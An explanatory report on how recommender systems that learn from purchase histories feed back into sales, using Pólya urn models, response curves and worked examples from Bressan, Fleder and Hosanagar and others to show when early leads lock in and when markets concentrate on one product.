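# How Recommendations Based on Past Purchases Can Concentrate a Market on One Product

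## How do recommendations feed back into purchases?

A recommender system is software that chooses which products to show a user, usually by learning from what users bought before. Online shops use these systems to suggest products, and streaming services use them to arrange films and songs. Netflix subscribers watched 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, and about 80% of that viewing came from recommendations, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026).

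A recommender that learns from purchases also causes some of them, which makes the process circular:

1. The shop records each purchase.
2. The recommender ranks products using that record.
3. Some buyers follow the ranking, while the rest choose by their own taste.
4. All these purchases enter the record, and the next ranking draws on them.

A product that sells slightly more at first, for whatever reason, can therefore rise in the ranking and then sell more because it rose. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates this cycle for online shopping and music listening. With a fixed probability, a simulated user takes an item from a list of 20 recommendations; otherwise the user chooses independently. The recommender retrains at the end of each simulated month. This only delays the feedback, since purchases in March still affect the recommendations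 that buyers see in April.

Step 4 mixes purchases caused by the ranking with purchases that buyers would have made anyway, and the two are hard to distinguish afterwards. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) uses the term "algorithmic confounding" for what happens when a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations. The platform then counts both kinds of purchase as evidence of taste.

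### From purchase history to ranking

A purchase history is the list of what a customer bought and when. Shops usually combine it with other data about the customer. In a compliance report for the European Union, Amazon (2026) lists orders, pages viewed, searches and returns among the data it uses to personalise suggestions. One example rule in the report depends on how many products in a category a customer bought "within a certain timeframe", so recent purchases can be counted separately from old ones.

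A collaborative filter is the usual way to rank products using many users' purchase histories. It recommends what similar users bought, without looking at the products' content. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives the example of a user named Peter who likes three films. The system finds three other users who liked the same films. All three also liked *Forrest Gump*, so the system recommends it to Peter first. Two of them liked *Pulp Fiction*, so it comes second.

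The simplest version works the same way with sales in place of likes. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) describes a filter that counts how often each customer bought each product, finds the customers whose counts are most similar to the target customer's, and recommends the most popular product among them. Amazon's best-known method compares products instead of customers. It treats item B as related to item A if buyers of A are unusually likely to buy B as well (Amazon Science, *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*). Other filters give each user and each product a short list of numbers, fitted to past behaviour, and multiply the two lists to predict how well the user and product match.

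All these methods struggle with a product that few people have bought. Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers, five of whom bought a certain novel, and the filter compares each customer with the 20 most similar ones. A random group of 20 would contain 0.01 buyers of the novel on average. Even if the group for a reader who might love the novel contained fifty times as many, the average would be only half a buyer, and the filter would rank the novel below any book that six of the 20 own. Product-to-product comparison has the same problem, because five sales are too few to establish that buyers of some other book are unusually likely to want this one.

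A missing sale is also ambiguous, because a customer who never bought the novel may dislike it or may never have seen it. De Pasquale and colleagues list this problem as exposure bias. In Aridor and colleagues' model of Netflix, the system consequently recommends the most popular title when it fails to identify a viewer's best one. They argue that better algorithms weaken this tendency by getting more out of the same data, so its strength varies between systems. Filters that match products by attributes such as author or genre avoid much of the problem. As Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, these filters do not need other users' data. They do depend on good descriptions of the products.

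### The quantities in the loop

Mathematical models strip all this down to a few numbers. They typically follow one product and lump its rivals together.

The product's unaided share, b, is the share it would have if nobody followed recommendations. The following probability, α, is the chance that a buyer follows the recommendation instead of their own taste when making a purchase. Platform statistics do not measure α directly. Calvano and colleagues cite older estimates that recommendations account for 75% of viewing on Netflix and 35% of pages visited on Amazon. They warn that such figures may overstate how much recommendations steer users, since users would have made some of those choices anyway.

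The recommender responds to the recorded share, x, which is the product's share of the purchases that the system currently uses. If the system uses all past purchases, x equals the cumulative share, which is the product's share of all purchases since the start. If it uses only the most recent ones, the two shares can differ. For example, a product with 700 of the first 1,000 sales but only four of the last ten has a cumulative share of 0.7, but its recorded share is 0.4 in a system with a memory length, m, of ten purchases. Bressan, Leucci and colleagues (2016) allow for both kinds of system in *The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties*.

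The last quantity, the amplification exponent β, describes how strongly the ranking favours leading products. In many models, the chance that the system recommends a product is proportional to its past sales raised to the power β. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) studies this rule among others. If two products have 60 and 40 recorded sales, an exponent of 1 gives the leader 60% of recommendations. An exponent of 2 gives it 69%, because 60² is 3,600 and 40² is 1,600. An exponent of one half gives it 55%, which is less than its share of sales.

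The papers use conflicting notation for these quantities, and sometimes use the same letter for different things. From here on, this report uses the symbols in the first column below.

| Symbol | Quantity | Letters in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| x | Recorded share | x in Bressan and colleagues, X in Fleder and Hosanagar |
| b | Unaided share | b in Bressan and colleagues, p in Fleder and Hosanagar |
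| α | Following probability | α in Bressan and colleagues, r in Fleder and Hosanagar, η in Barlacchi and colleagues |
| β | Amplification exponent | β in Gottfried and Grosskinsky, whose α means a product's attractiveness |
| m | Memory length | Bressan and colleagues use m for the number of products |

### The response curve

These numbers combine into a response curve, f(x), which gives the chance that the next purchase is the product when its recorded share is x. With probability 1 − α the buyer follows personal taste and picks the product with chance b. With probability α the buyer follows the recommendation. If the system recommends in proportion to recorded sales (β = 1), the recommendation is the product with chance x, so

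f(x) = (1 − α)b + αx.

Let b be 0.6 and α be 0.5, so that f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x. Suppose a lucky run has raised the product's recorded share to 0.8. The chance that the next buyer takes it is then 0.7, which is below 0.8, so new purchases lower the share on average. At a recorded share of 0.4, the chance is 0.5, so new purchases raise the share on average. At 0.6, the chance is also 0.6, so new purchases leave the share unchanged on average. A share is stable if f(x) equals x there and the share tends to return to it after small deviations.

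A share can reproduce itself without being stable. If every buyer follows the recommendation (α = 1) and β is 2, a recorded share of 0.5 gives a chance of 0.5, but a share of 0.51 gives a chance of 0.52, and the gap from an even split keeps widening. Later sections use theorems to address whether sales settle at a stable share, and at which one if the curve has several.

### Two measures of concentration

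In a market with more than two products, one product's share doesn't show how sales are divided among the rest, so researchers mostly use one of two summary numbers. An example is a market in which three products have 60, 30 and 10 sales.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of squared market shares, here 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Competition authorities compute it from firms' shares in percent, which multiplies it by 10,000, to 4,600 points in this case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page puts the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800 points. That threshold means little for a model with three products, where even an equal split gives 3,333 points. The scale from zero to one is less common in official documents, as ProMarket (2024) notes, but it suits such models better.

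The Gini coefficient measures inequality in sales across products, from 0 when all products sell equally to nearly 1 when one of many products makes every sale. Barlacchi and colleagues add up the differences in sales between every pair of products, counting each pair twice, and divide by 2 × the number of products squared × the average sales per product. If three products have 60, 30 and 10 sales, the pairs differ by 30, 50 and 20. These add up to 100, or 200 when counted twice. Dividing by 2 × 3² × 33.3, or 600, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.33. If one product made every sale, the coefficient would be 0.67, the maximum for three products.

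The two measures can give conflicting results for the same market. If a fourth product is added and nobody buys it, the HHI stays at 0.46, because a share of zero adds nothing to the sum, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.5. A catalogue with many unsold items therefore has a high Gini coefficient even when several products share the sales fairly evenly.

### Ten purchases by hand

Suppose two products, A and B, appeal equally to buyers, so each has an unaided share of 0.5. The shop starts with one recorded sale of each and recommends each product with a probability equal to its share of all recorded sales. If every buyer follows the recommendation, this is a Pólya urn, a random process in which someone draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour, making that colour more likely in later draws. The table shows one possible run of ten purchases. Its last column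 gives the odds for the same record when only half of the buyers follow recommendations.

| Purchase | Product bought | Recorded sales, A to B | Chance that the next sale is A (α = 1) | Same chance (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | A | 2 to 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 2 | A | 3 to 1 | 75% | 63% |
| 3 | B | 3 to 2 | 60% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 4 to 2 | 67% | 58% |
| 5 | A | 5 to 2 | 71% | 61% |
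| 6 | B | 5 to 3 | 63% | 56% |
| 7 | A | 6 to 3 | 67% | 58% |
| 8 | A | 7 to 3 | 70% | 60% |
| 9 | A | 8 to 3 | 73% | 61% |
| 10 | B | 8 to 4 | 67% | 58% |

The first buyer could just as well have received B. That one sale raised A's chance from 50% to 67%, while a sale of B would have lowered it to 33%. The ninth purchase was also of A, but it added only three points because the record already held 10 other sales, so chance has more effect on early sales than on late ones. When only half of the buyers follow the recommendation, the first sale still raises A's chance, but by eight points instead of 17.

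In ten fair coin flips, one side comes up at least seven times with probability 34%. In the urn with α = 1, every split of ten sales from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely, so one product takes at least seven with probability 73%. The first sale also has a lasting effect. If it goes to A, then after ten purchases A has sold more than B with probability 73%, and B has sold more with probability 18%. With coin flips, those figures would be 50% and 25%.

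This record keeps every sale permanently. A system with memory length m instead drops the first sale after m more purchases, and that sale then no longer directly affects the ranking.

### Other causes of dominance

A product can take over a market for reasons unrelated to recommendations. A better product, for example, would lead even with the recommender switched off, because more people want it. Quality and feedback from past sales can also work together. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a market in which consumers see past purchases and try a product before deciding whether to buy it. If one of two products is even slightly better, it eventually takes the whole market, while chance decides the final shares if they are equally good. A monopoly therefore doesn't prove that feedback picked an arbitrary winner, and feedback may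 have contributed even when the better product won.

Network effects look even more like the loop because past sales again raise future sales, but they do so by making the product more useful. Gottfried and Grosskinsky give the example of electric cars: as more people drive them, the charging network becomes denser, which makes an electric car more attractive to the next buyer. They describe this with the same urn mathematics. An extra charging station helps every driver, whereas a higher place in a ranking changes only how many people notice or choose the product.

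A seller can pay to promote a product to a prominent position even if it has no sales record. Amazon states that the profiling behind its store recommendations does not relate to an online advertising service. But if orders that began with an advertisement enter the purchase history, an advertising campaign can give a product the early lead that the feedback loop then increases.

Sales data alone are rarely enough to tell which of these causes is at work. Calvano and colleagues point out that products that sell well at the top of a results page might have sold well anywhere on it. To find out, one has to compare a product's sales with its sales under a different arrangement, such as leaving it out of the featured spots or listing everything alphabetically. An alphabetical list still favours whatever comes first, so even that comparison gives only a rough estimate of the product's unaided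 share.

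## Does an early lead last when recommendations mirror past sales?

When the system recommends each product in proportion to its recorded sales (β = 1), how long an early lead lasts depends mainly on whether any buyers ignore the recommendations. If every buyer follows them (α = 1), the lead lasts forever on average. If even a few buyers choose for themselves, the lead eventually fades, though that can take longer than any shop will stay in business.

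### When every buyer follows

With α = 1 and β = 1, the response curve is f(x) = x. A product with 70% of recorded sales has a 70% chance of making the next one, so new purchases don't change its share on average. The same is true at any other share. This is the Pólya urn from the ten-purchase example. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, notes that every share is a fixed point of this urn, so the market is not drawn toward any particular share.

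The product's share still settles down, because late purchases barely move it: the 10,001st sale in a record shifts any share by a hundredth of a point at most. Where the share settles differs from run to run. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the standard result. If the record starts with r sales of product A and s sales of product B, A's long-run share is random and follows a Beta distribution, with a density proportional to

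x^(r−1) × (1 − x)^(s−1).

If each product starts with one sale, both exponents are zero and the density is flat, so A is as likely to end up near 3% as near 50% or 97%. A's average long-run share is r/(r + s), the same as its starting share. A product with 60 of the first 100 sales therefore has an expected long-run share of 60%.

The proof uses the fact that the order of sales doesn't affect their probability. Starting from one sale each, the sequence A, A, B has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The sequence B, A, A has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti then implies that the urn behaves exactly as if someone had drawn a number p at random before the first sale, and every buyer had then chosen A independently with probability p. In the shop, the early sales have the same effect as that draw.

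After the ten purchases in the earlier table, A led by eight sales to four. If every later buyer follows the recommendations, A's long-run share averages 67% with a standard deviation of 13 points, and A has an 89% chance of keeping more than half of the market. If A instead led by 80 sales to 40, the average would still be 67%, but the standard deviation would fall to four points and A would be almost certain to keep its majority. So the size of the starting record matters as much as the ratio. A process like this can settle at a random level, which economists call "lock-in". Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation before they accept that this can happen.

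### When a few buyers choose for themselves

Another urn in Pemantle's survey shows how little it takes to remove this lock-in. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds balls of both colours, for example 1,000 of the colour drawn and one of the other. That is very nearly Pólya's rule, yet the split always approaches 50–50. For the shop, this rule gives a response curve with b = 0.5 and α = 0.998, which means that only one purchase in 500 follows the buyer's own taste.

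Subtracting x from the response curve f(x) = (1 − α)b + αx shows why:

f(x) − x = (1 − α)(b − x).

When α is 1, the right-hand side is zero at every share. For any lower α, new purchases push the share towards b from both sides, as in the earlier example with b = 0.6. The value of α determines how strong this push is, but doesn't change the fact that it leads to b.

### A market of linked buyers

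So far all buyers have shared one taste and one record. Bressan and colleagues built a model in which both can differ between buyers. Each user in it has

- a buying rate, which is the chance that the next purchase in the market is theirs;
- a taste, which is a fixed probability for each product;
- a following probability α, which may differ between users but must be below 1;
- a set of trust weights on other users, which add up to 1;
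- a list of purchases made before the recommender started.

One purchase then works as follows:

1. The model picks a user at random, according to the buying rates.
2. With probability 1 − α, that user picks a product by taste.
3. Otherwise the user picks another user at random, according to the trust weights.
4. The system draws one purchase from that second user's record, and the first user buys the same product.

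The trust weights can represent more than friendship. If every user trusts all users equally and all buy at the same rate, the model describes a shop that recommends products in proportion to total sales. If the weights reflect similar purchase histories, the model resembles a collaborative filter. A user who puts weight on themselves tends to buy the same things again. The model makes an important simplification by keeping the weights fixed. A working collaborative filter recalculates which users are similar as purchases come in, so its recommendations also affect its future weights.

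In step 4, the system can weight all past purchases equally, use only the last ten, or let their influence decline gradually. The weights can depend on when a purchase took place but not on which product it was, so this excludes a shop that gives extra weight to sponsored or highly rated items.

### Why the starting record drops out

Bressan and colleagues place one condition on these weights. The expected weight of any single purchase must approach zero as time passes, a condition they call "the past fades away". A system with a limited memory meets it, and so does one that weights all purchases equally, because each purchase's share shrinks as the total grows.

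Now follow one product and let b be the list of all users' tastes for it. Let A be the matrix with the users' following probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, let I be the identity matrix, and let W be the trust matrix, in which each row holds one user's trust weights. If the past fades away, the expected recorded shares approach

x∞ = (I − AW)⁻¹(I − A)b.

"Expected" means averaged over all the ways in which chance could play out. The formula is the solution to a set of simple equations, one for each user:

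long-run share = (1 − α) × own taste + α × weighted average of the trusted users' long-run shares.

This is the response curve again, with the trusted users' records in place of a single shared one.

The proof tracks the gap between each user's expected recorded share and the limit. A recorded share is a weighted average over past purchases, each of which came from either taste or following. The taste part is the same in the equation for the limit, so it cancels. The gap therefore equals α times a weighted average of earlier gaps, plus a remainder from the starting record that shrinks to zero.

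Suppose that α is 0.5 for everyone and that, from some date on, no gap exceeds 40 points. After enough further purchases, anything older than that date has almost no weight. New gaps are then at most half of 40 points plus a small remainder, which is below 30. Repeating the argument from later dates lowers the bound to 22.5 points, then to about 17, and on towards zero. For any α below 1, each round multiplies the bound by (1 + α)/2, which is also below 1. However, the rounds may get very long, because each lasts until the purchases made before it have almost no weight.

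The argument depends on the response curve f being a straight line. In that case, the average of f(x) over the possible shares equals f at the average share, so the expected share can be tracked without knowing the full distribution of shares. This doesn't hold with squared shares. For example, if the share is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the average of the squares is 0.34, but the square of the average is 0.25.

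The condition on the past is also necessary. Bressan and colleagues give a counterexample in which everyone bought the same product before the start and the system keeps recommending from that purchase alone. If that product has an unaided share of 10% and half of purchases follow recommendations, it keeps 55% of sales forever. If the system instead switches periodically between two such old purchases, the shares never settle. A shop with a permanent shelf of launch-week bestsellers would also break the condition.

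### Whose tastes the long-run share reflects

With α below 1, the limit does not depend on the starting records, so a product's first-day lead eventually has no effect on its expected share. The limit is a weighted average of the users' tastes, because the matrix (I − AW)⁻¹(I − A) has no negative entries and each of its rows sums to 1. If all users have the same taste b, the product's long-run share is therefore b, which is also its unaided share. If tastes differ, its long-run share still cannot exceed the share that its keenest buyer would give it. Recommendations of this kind can shift the market only by making some buyers' tastes count for more than others'.

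Two users are enough to show such a shift. The first would choose the product 80% of the time and the second 20%. If they follow recommendations at all, each does so half of the time.

| Arrangement | First user's long-run share | Second user's long-run share | Whole market | Market without recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows the other | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the second follows the first | 80% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
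| Each follows the other, and the first buys three times as often | 60% | 40% | 55% | 65% |

When the two users trust each other, their shares move closer together, but the market stays at 50%. If only the second user follows the first, the second user's share becomes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the first user's stays at 80%, and the market moves to 65%. In the third arrangement, recommendations lower the product's market share by ten percentage points because the first user, who likes the product and accounts for most sales, now copies half of their purchases from someone who doesn't like it.

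Bressan and colleagues summarise such effects in an influence score for each user. Any purchase late in the process can be traced back, through each purchase that was copied because of a recommendation, to a buyer who followed their own taste. A user's influence is the probability that this trail ends with them. In the second arrangement, the first user has an influence of 75%, and 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 gives the market share of 65%.

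The calculation generalises personalised PageRank, a variant of Google's original method for ranking web pages, with trust weights in place of links. It also matches the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. A user's Shapley value for the product's market share is their influence multiplied by their taste for the product. Shapley values usually take too long to compute for large groups, but here a computer can find them efficiently.

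### How long an early lead takes to fade

The theorem gives the long-run outcome but not how quickly the system approaches it. For a system that weights all past purchases equally, Bressan and colleagues state that the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(α−1), where t is the number of purchases and α is the highest following probability of any user. Their conference paper omits the proof, but calculations for a single shared record give the same exponent. One is in *Phase transition and information cascade in a voting model* (Hisakado and Mori, 2009), where "copycat" voters choose in proportion to the votes so far and "independent" voters follow their own views. This is the same loop, with votes in place of sales.

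The exponent comes from two effects that slow the return. When the record holds n purchases, the next one changes the expected gap by a fraction (1 − α)/(n + 1). A high α weakens the push towards b, and a long record dilutes every new purchase. Adding up these small steps, as Franchini does for linear response curves in general, shows that when a large record grows from n₀ to n purchases,

new gap = old gap × (n₀/n)^(1−α).

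To halve the gap, the record must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/(1−α)).

| Following probability α | Growth in the record that halves the gap | Growth that cuts the gap to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 2.4 times | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

Suppose a product has 80% of a shop's first 1,000 sales, although only half of the buyers would choose it unaided. With α = 0.2, its expected share falls to 65% by the time the shop has made about 2,400 sales in total. With α = 0.9, the same fall takes about a million sales, or roughly a thousand years at a constant 1,000 sales a year. A growing shop would get there sooner because the fall depends on the number of purchases rather than the time elapsed. If cumulative sales doubled every year, it would take ten years.

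Tracing copied purchases back to their origins helps explain why an early lead can last so long. With α = 0.9 and a record of about a million sales, half of all recorded sales trace back through chains of recommendations to the first 1,000. In the example from Friedman's urn, with one independent purchase in 500, the record would have to grow by a factor of roughly 2^500 before the gap halved. The lead disappears in the limit, but no market would ever have enough sales to come near that limit.

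When a product's share declines slowly, it can keep selling even if no buyer would choose it without a recommendation. Hisakado and Mori solve the equivalent voting case, in which no independent voter chooses a particular candidate (b = 0). The candidate's share approaches zero, but its number of votes keeps growing in proportion to t^α. With α = 0.9, a product that starts with 100 of the first 1,000 sales can expect about 50,000 of the first million, so its share falls only from 10% to 5%.

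### Averages and single markets

Bressan and colleagues proved convergence in expectation, which does not determine where a single market will settle. In a Pólya urn with two products that start with one sale each, each product's expected share is 50% at every step, but individual runs settle at other shares. Bressan and colleagues left open whether the cumulative shares in their model also converge in each run.

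Pemantle presents a theorem that answers the question when all buyers share one taste and one record that keeps every purchase. The theorem extends 1980 work by Hill, Lane and Sudderth and applies to any continuous response curve. With probability 1, the share converges to a value that the curve maps to itself. For α below 1, the only such value is b, the unaided share, so every market converges to b with probability 1. The proof compares the systematic push with the random noise. The nth purchase moves the share by roughly 1/n. The sum of 1/n is infinite, so a steady push can eventually close any gap, but the sum of 1/n² is finite, so the random movements after a late enough date are too small to prevent this.

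*Networks of reinforced stochastic processes* (Aletti, Crimaldi and Ghiglietti, 2022) studies a model closely related to the one with linked buyers. It is the network version of α = 1, in which people choose only by their own and others' accumulated inclinations. If everyone influences everyone else at least indirectly and all past choices count equally, they all settle at the same share. Chance still decides which share, so linking the buyers does not remove the lock-in.

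*Interacting Urns on Directed Networks with Node-Dependent Sampling and Reinforcement* (Kaur and Sahasrabudhe, 2023) describes a model in which some urns are "stubborn", meaning that their contents never change, much like a fixed taste. If even one stubborn urn feeds into a connected network, every urn in the network converges to a predictable share with probability 1. When the other urns follow Pólya's rule, the formula for this share has the same form as the limit of Bressan and colleagues. This makes convergence in single markets very plausible for systems with a complete memory, but it doesn't prove it for the original model, because every urn in the network receives new balls at every step, whereas real buyers buy at different rates.

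Even when every run converges, markets can differ widely for a very long time. Hisakado and Mori found that the random variation between runs shrinks at the usual rate for independent choices only if α is below one half. At one half it shrinks slightly more slowly, and above one half the variance declines as t^(2α−2). The next table applies the model to two equally good products that start with one sale each. It gives the standard deviation of one product's share, which is roughly how far a typical run lies from an even split.

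| Following probability α | After 1,000 purchases | After 100,000 purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.2 | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.5 | 3.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.9 | 18 points | 12 points |
| 1 | 29 points | 29 points |

At α = 0.2, the loop is barely noticeable. At α = 0.9, a shop with 100,000 sales can easily have a 62 to 38 split between two products that appeal equally to buyers. Its sales data would look much like lock-in, although by the theorem the split evens out in the long run.

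### Tests on real social networks

Bressan and colleagues ran their model on six social networks to find out how much influence differs between real people. The smallest was a sample of 63,731 Facebook users, and the largest was a map of Twitter with 41.7 million accounts. They set α to 0.2 for everyone and assigned tastes from several standard distributions. Recommendations never changed the product's long-run market share by more than 0.2% of its share without them.

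Influence was fairly evenly spread in all six networks, with Gini coefficients from 0.08 to 0.18. The most influential individuals had more than 80 times as much influence as the average user, but that is very little in a network of this size. Having many followers guaranteed influence, but some users were influential without many followers. One Google+ user with 243 followers ranked 88th by influence but only 11,155th by number of followers. Of those followers, 34 followed nobody else, so they copied this user whenever they took a recommendation.

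Bressan and colleagues' conclusion that social networks protect markets from distortion depends a good deal on how their experiment assigned tastes. The tastes came from standard distributions, not from data on the users, so influential users were no more inclined than others to like the product, and differences in influence averaged out. On the large Twitter network, 0.6% of users held 10% of the influence. If these users always chose a certain product and everyone else chose it 5% of the time, its market share would be 5.6% without recommendations and 14.5% with them. Products that appeal especially to well-connected people could therefore gain a lot even in these networks.

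The outcome also changed when the researchers added an artificial node that every user trusted to some degree and that always recommended the product. They compare this node to a media tycoon. It held between 3.4% and 13.4% of all influence, depending on the network, and the product's market share rose to between 105% and 150% of its original level. The relative increase depends heavily on the product's initial popularity. For a product with an unaided share of 10%, an influence of 13.4% would more than double its share, to about 22% (0.866 × 10% + 13.4%). A shop that promotes one item to all its customers is more like this node than like an ordinary user.

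All of these figures depend on the choice of α. When α is 0.2, four purchases in five directly reflect the buyer's own taste, so no node can hold more than about a fifth of the influence. Bressan and colleagues considered 0.2 generous to the recommender, and Raghavan, one of the colleagues, called it "abnormally large" in a talk (*Three One results on recommendation systems*). That judgment may have been reasonable for online shops in 2016. A value well above 0.2 is at least possible for streaming, given Netflix's figure of 80% of viewing, although that figure does not measure α. At α = 0.9, the limit on a single node's influence would be about 90%.

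The model applies only to things people buy repeatedly, such as groceries, restaurant meals or evenings at a club. It assumes that users have fixed tastes and can buy the same product any number of times. A reader rarely buys a second copy of a novel, so each sale removes a potential buyer and changes the chance that a remaining customer wants the book. Bressan and colleagues left books and films for future work. Their theorem also doesn't cover systems that favour leading products more than in proportion to sales; they only simulated those. In systems with a short memory, a product's recorded share keeps fluctuating even after its expected share has settled.

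## What happens when the system recommends only the best seller?

Lock-in can return if the display rule changes slightly. Suppose the shop keeps the same sales record and its buyers have the same tastes, but it always shows the product that has sold more instead of choosing products in proportion to their sales. An early lead can then last forever, even if many buyers choose for themselves, and the leader isn't always the product most buyers prefer. Fleder and Hosanagar proved this for a market with two products and worked out the possible long-run shares and the probability of each.

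### The two-urn model

The first urn in their model represents taste. A fraction b of its balls are white, for product A, and the rest are black, for product B. The second urn holds the sales record of a group of similar buyers and starts with one ball of each colour. Each purchase has four steps:

1. The buyer draws a ball from the first urn and puts it back. It shows what the buyer would choose unaided.
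2. The system recommends the product with more balls in the second urn, or tosses a coin if they are tied.
3. With probability α, the buyer takes the recommended product. Otherwise the buyer keeps the original choice.
4. A ball in the colour of the purchased product goes into the second urn.

Step 2 is a simplified form of the basic collaborative filter. The model covers which product people buy, not whether they buy one. This suits a subscription service, where someone has decided to watch a film but hasn't picked one yet.

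The response curve now consists of two flat pieces with a jump between them:

| A's recorded share x | Chance that the next purchase is A |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | (1 − α)b |
| Exactly 0.5 | (1 − α)b + α/2 |
| Above 0.5 | (1 − α)b + α |

### Two possible long-run shares

While A trails, it gets no recommendations and makes a fraction (1 − α)b of new sales. If this fraction is below one half, A's recorded share moves towards it and A keeps trailing. While A leads, it gets every recommendation and makes a fraction (1 − α)b + α of new sales. If this fraction is above one half, A keeps leading. The only possible long-run shares are therefore (1 − α)b and (1 − α)b + α, which differ by α.

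If most buyers prefer A, so that b is above 0.5, A can always hold a lead. B can hold one only if b(1 − α) is below one half, which means that

α > 1 − 1/(2b).

The threshold is 17% for b = 0.6, 29% for b = 0.7 and 44% for b = 0.9, and it never exceeds 50%. So once more than half of purchases follow recommendations, either product can keep the lead, no matter how lopsided buyers' tastes are.

The leader's share stays below 100% because a fraction 1 − α of purchases still follow taste, and some of those go to the other product. The leader already receives every recommendation, so its chance of making the next sale is the same with 51% of recorded sales as with 95%.

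### How one product takes the lead for good

In their proof, Fleder and Hosanagar track A's margin, defined as its recorded sales minus B's. Each purchase moves the margin up or down by one, and the odds depend only on which product, if either, leads. With b = 0.7 and α = 0.5, the margin has an 85% chance of rising if A leads, 60% if they are tied and 35% if B leads.

The proof then uses a standard result about random walks. If a product is one sale ahead and makes each new sale with probability h, where h is above one half, the probability that its rival ever catches up is (1 − h)/h. This is 0.15/0.85, or 18%, when A is ahead and 0.35/0.65, or 54%, when B is ahead.

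Starting from a tie, A therefore has a 0.6 × (1 − 0.15/0.85) = 49.4% chance of taking the lead and keeping it. B's chance is 0.4 × (1 − 0.35/0.65) = 18.5%. In the other 32.1% of cases the products tie again, and the same odds apply from there. The ties eventually stop, because each one has a 67.9% chance of being the last. A's chance of becoming the permanent leader is thus 49.4/67.9, or 73%, and B's is 27%. The system recommends the permanent leader from then on, so A's share settles at 85% if A leads and 35% if B does.

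The safety of a lead depends on its size in number of sales, not in percentage points. In this example, B eventually loses a three-sale lead with probability 0.54³, or 16%, but a ten-sale lead with probability of only 0.2%. A eventually loses a three-sale lead with probability of only 0.5%.

### Four worked examples

The table gives the results of these formulas for the four pairs of values that Fleder and Hosanagar discuss. A is the more popular product in each pair. The probabilities are for a record that starts with one sale of each product.

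| b | α | A's long-run share if A leads | Probability | A's long-run share if B leads | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 92.5% | 100% | – | – |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 70% | 81% | 45% | 19% |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 85% | 73% | 35% | 27% |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 89% | 52% | 14% | 48% |

In the first row, the recommender only strengthens an existing preference. If B got ahead, A would still get 67.5% of new sales and soon overtake it. In the last row, taste has little effect on which product wins. B wins almost half of the time and then takes 86% of the market, although 55% of buyers would have chosen A. Fleder and Hosanagar conclude that recommenders can create hits, with one product sure to become dominant but no way to tell in advance which one.

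### When concentration falls

In the second row, the recommender can make the market more even. Without it, A would have 60% of sales. If B gains the permanent lead, B ends up with only 55%, because the recommendations barely outweigh the buyers' preference for A.

It follows from the two formulas for the long-run shares that a victory for B makes the market more even than it would be without recommendations if α is between 1 − 1/(2b), the threshold above which B can hold a lead, and twice that value. Just above the threshold, B's victory leaves the market close to an even split. At twice the threshold, B's share equals the share A would have had without recommendations, and beyond that point any outcome is more concentrated than a market without them. For b = 0.6, B's victory makes the market more even if α is between 17% and 33%. The example with b = 0.7 and α = 0.5 also meets this condition,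 since a 65 to 35 split in B's favour is slightly more even than a 70 to 30 split in A's.

Concentration still rises on average for most values of b and α. With two products, the Gini coefficient equals the distance between either product's share and one half. For b = 0.6 and α = 0.25, the coefficient is 0.10 without recommendations. With recommendations, it averages 0.17, even though it drops to 0.05 in the 19% of markets where B leads.

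Expected concentration falls when one product is far more popular and the recommender is strong. With b = 0.95 and α = 0.6, B has a 16% chance of becoming the leader, with 62% of sales, and the expected Gini coefficient drops from 0.45 to 0.42. Fleder and Hosanagar describe such cases as largely an artefact of the starting conditions. The sales record starts with the two products equal, as if buyers had no preference, so the first recommendation is equally likely to be either one, and a strong recommender turns an unlikely first sale into a lasting lead. They illustrate the effect of a single early sale with b = 0.99 and α = 0.99, where B makes the first sale about half of the time and almost every later buyer follows. By their formula, however, concentration would rise slightly with these values, because B would take 99.01% of sales when it leads, compared with A's 99% without recommendations.

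The exception mostly disappears if the record starts with purchases that reflect taste. If the first three buyers choose before the shop turns on the recommender, B's chance in the case with b = 0.95 falls from 16% to 0.4%. The expected Gini coefficient is then 0.48, higher than without recommendations. Fleder and Hosanagar likewise report that the regions where concentration falls begin to shrink after only a few such purchases.

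### New products and established ones

The less popular product's chance of winning also depends heavily on whether the two products start even. In the example with b = 0.7 and α = 0.5, B's chance is 27% from an even start and 97% with a head start of five sales, which a launch promotion could easily provide.

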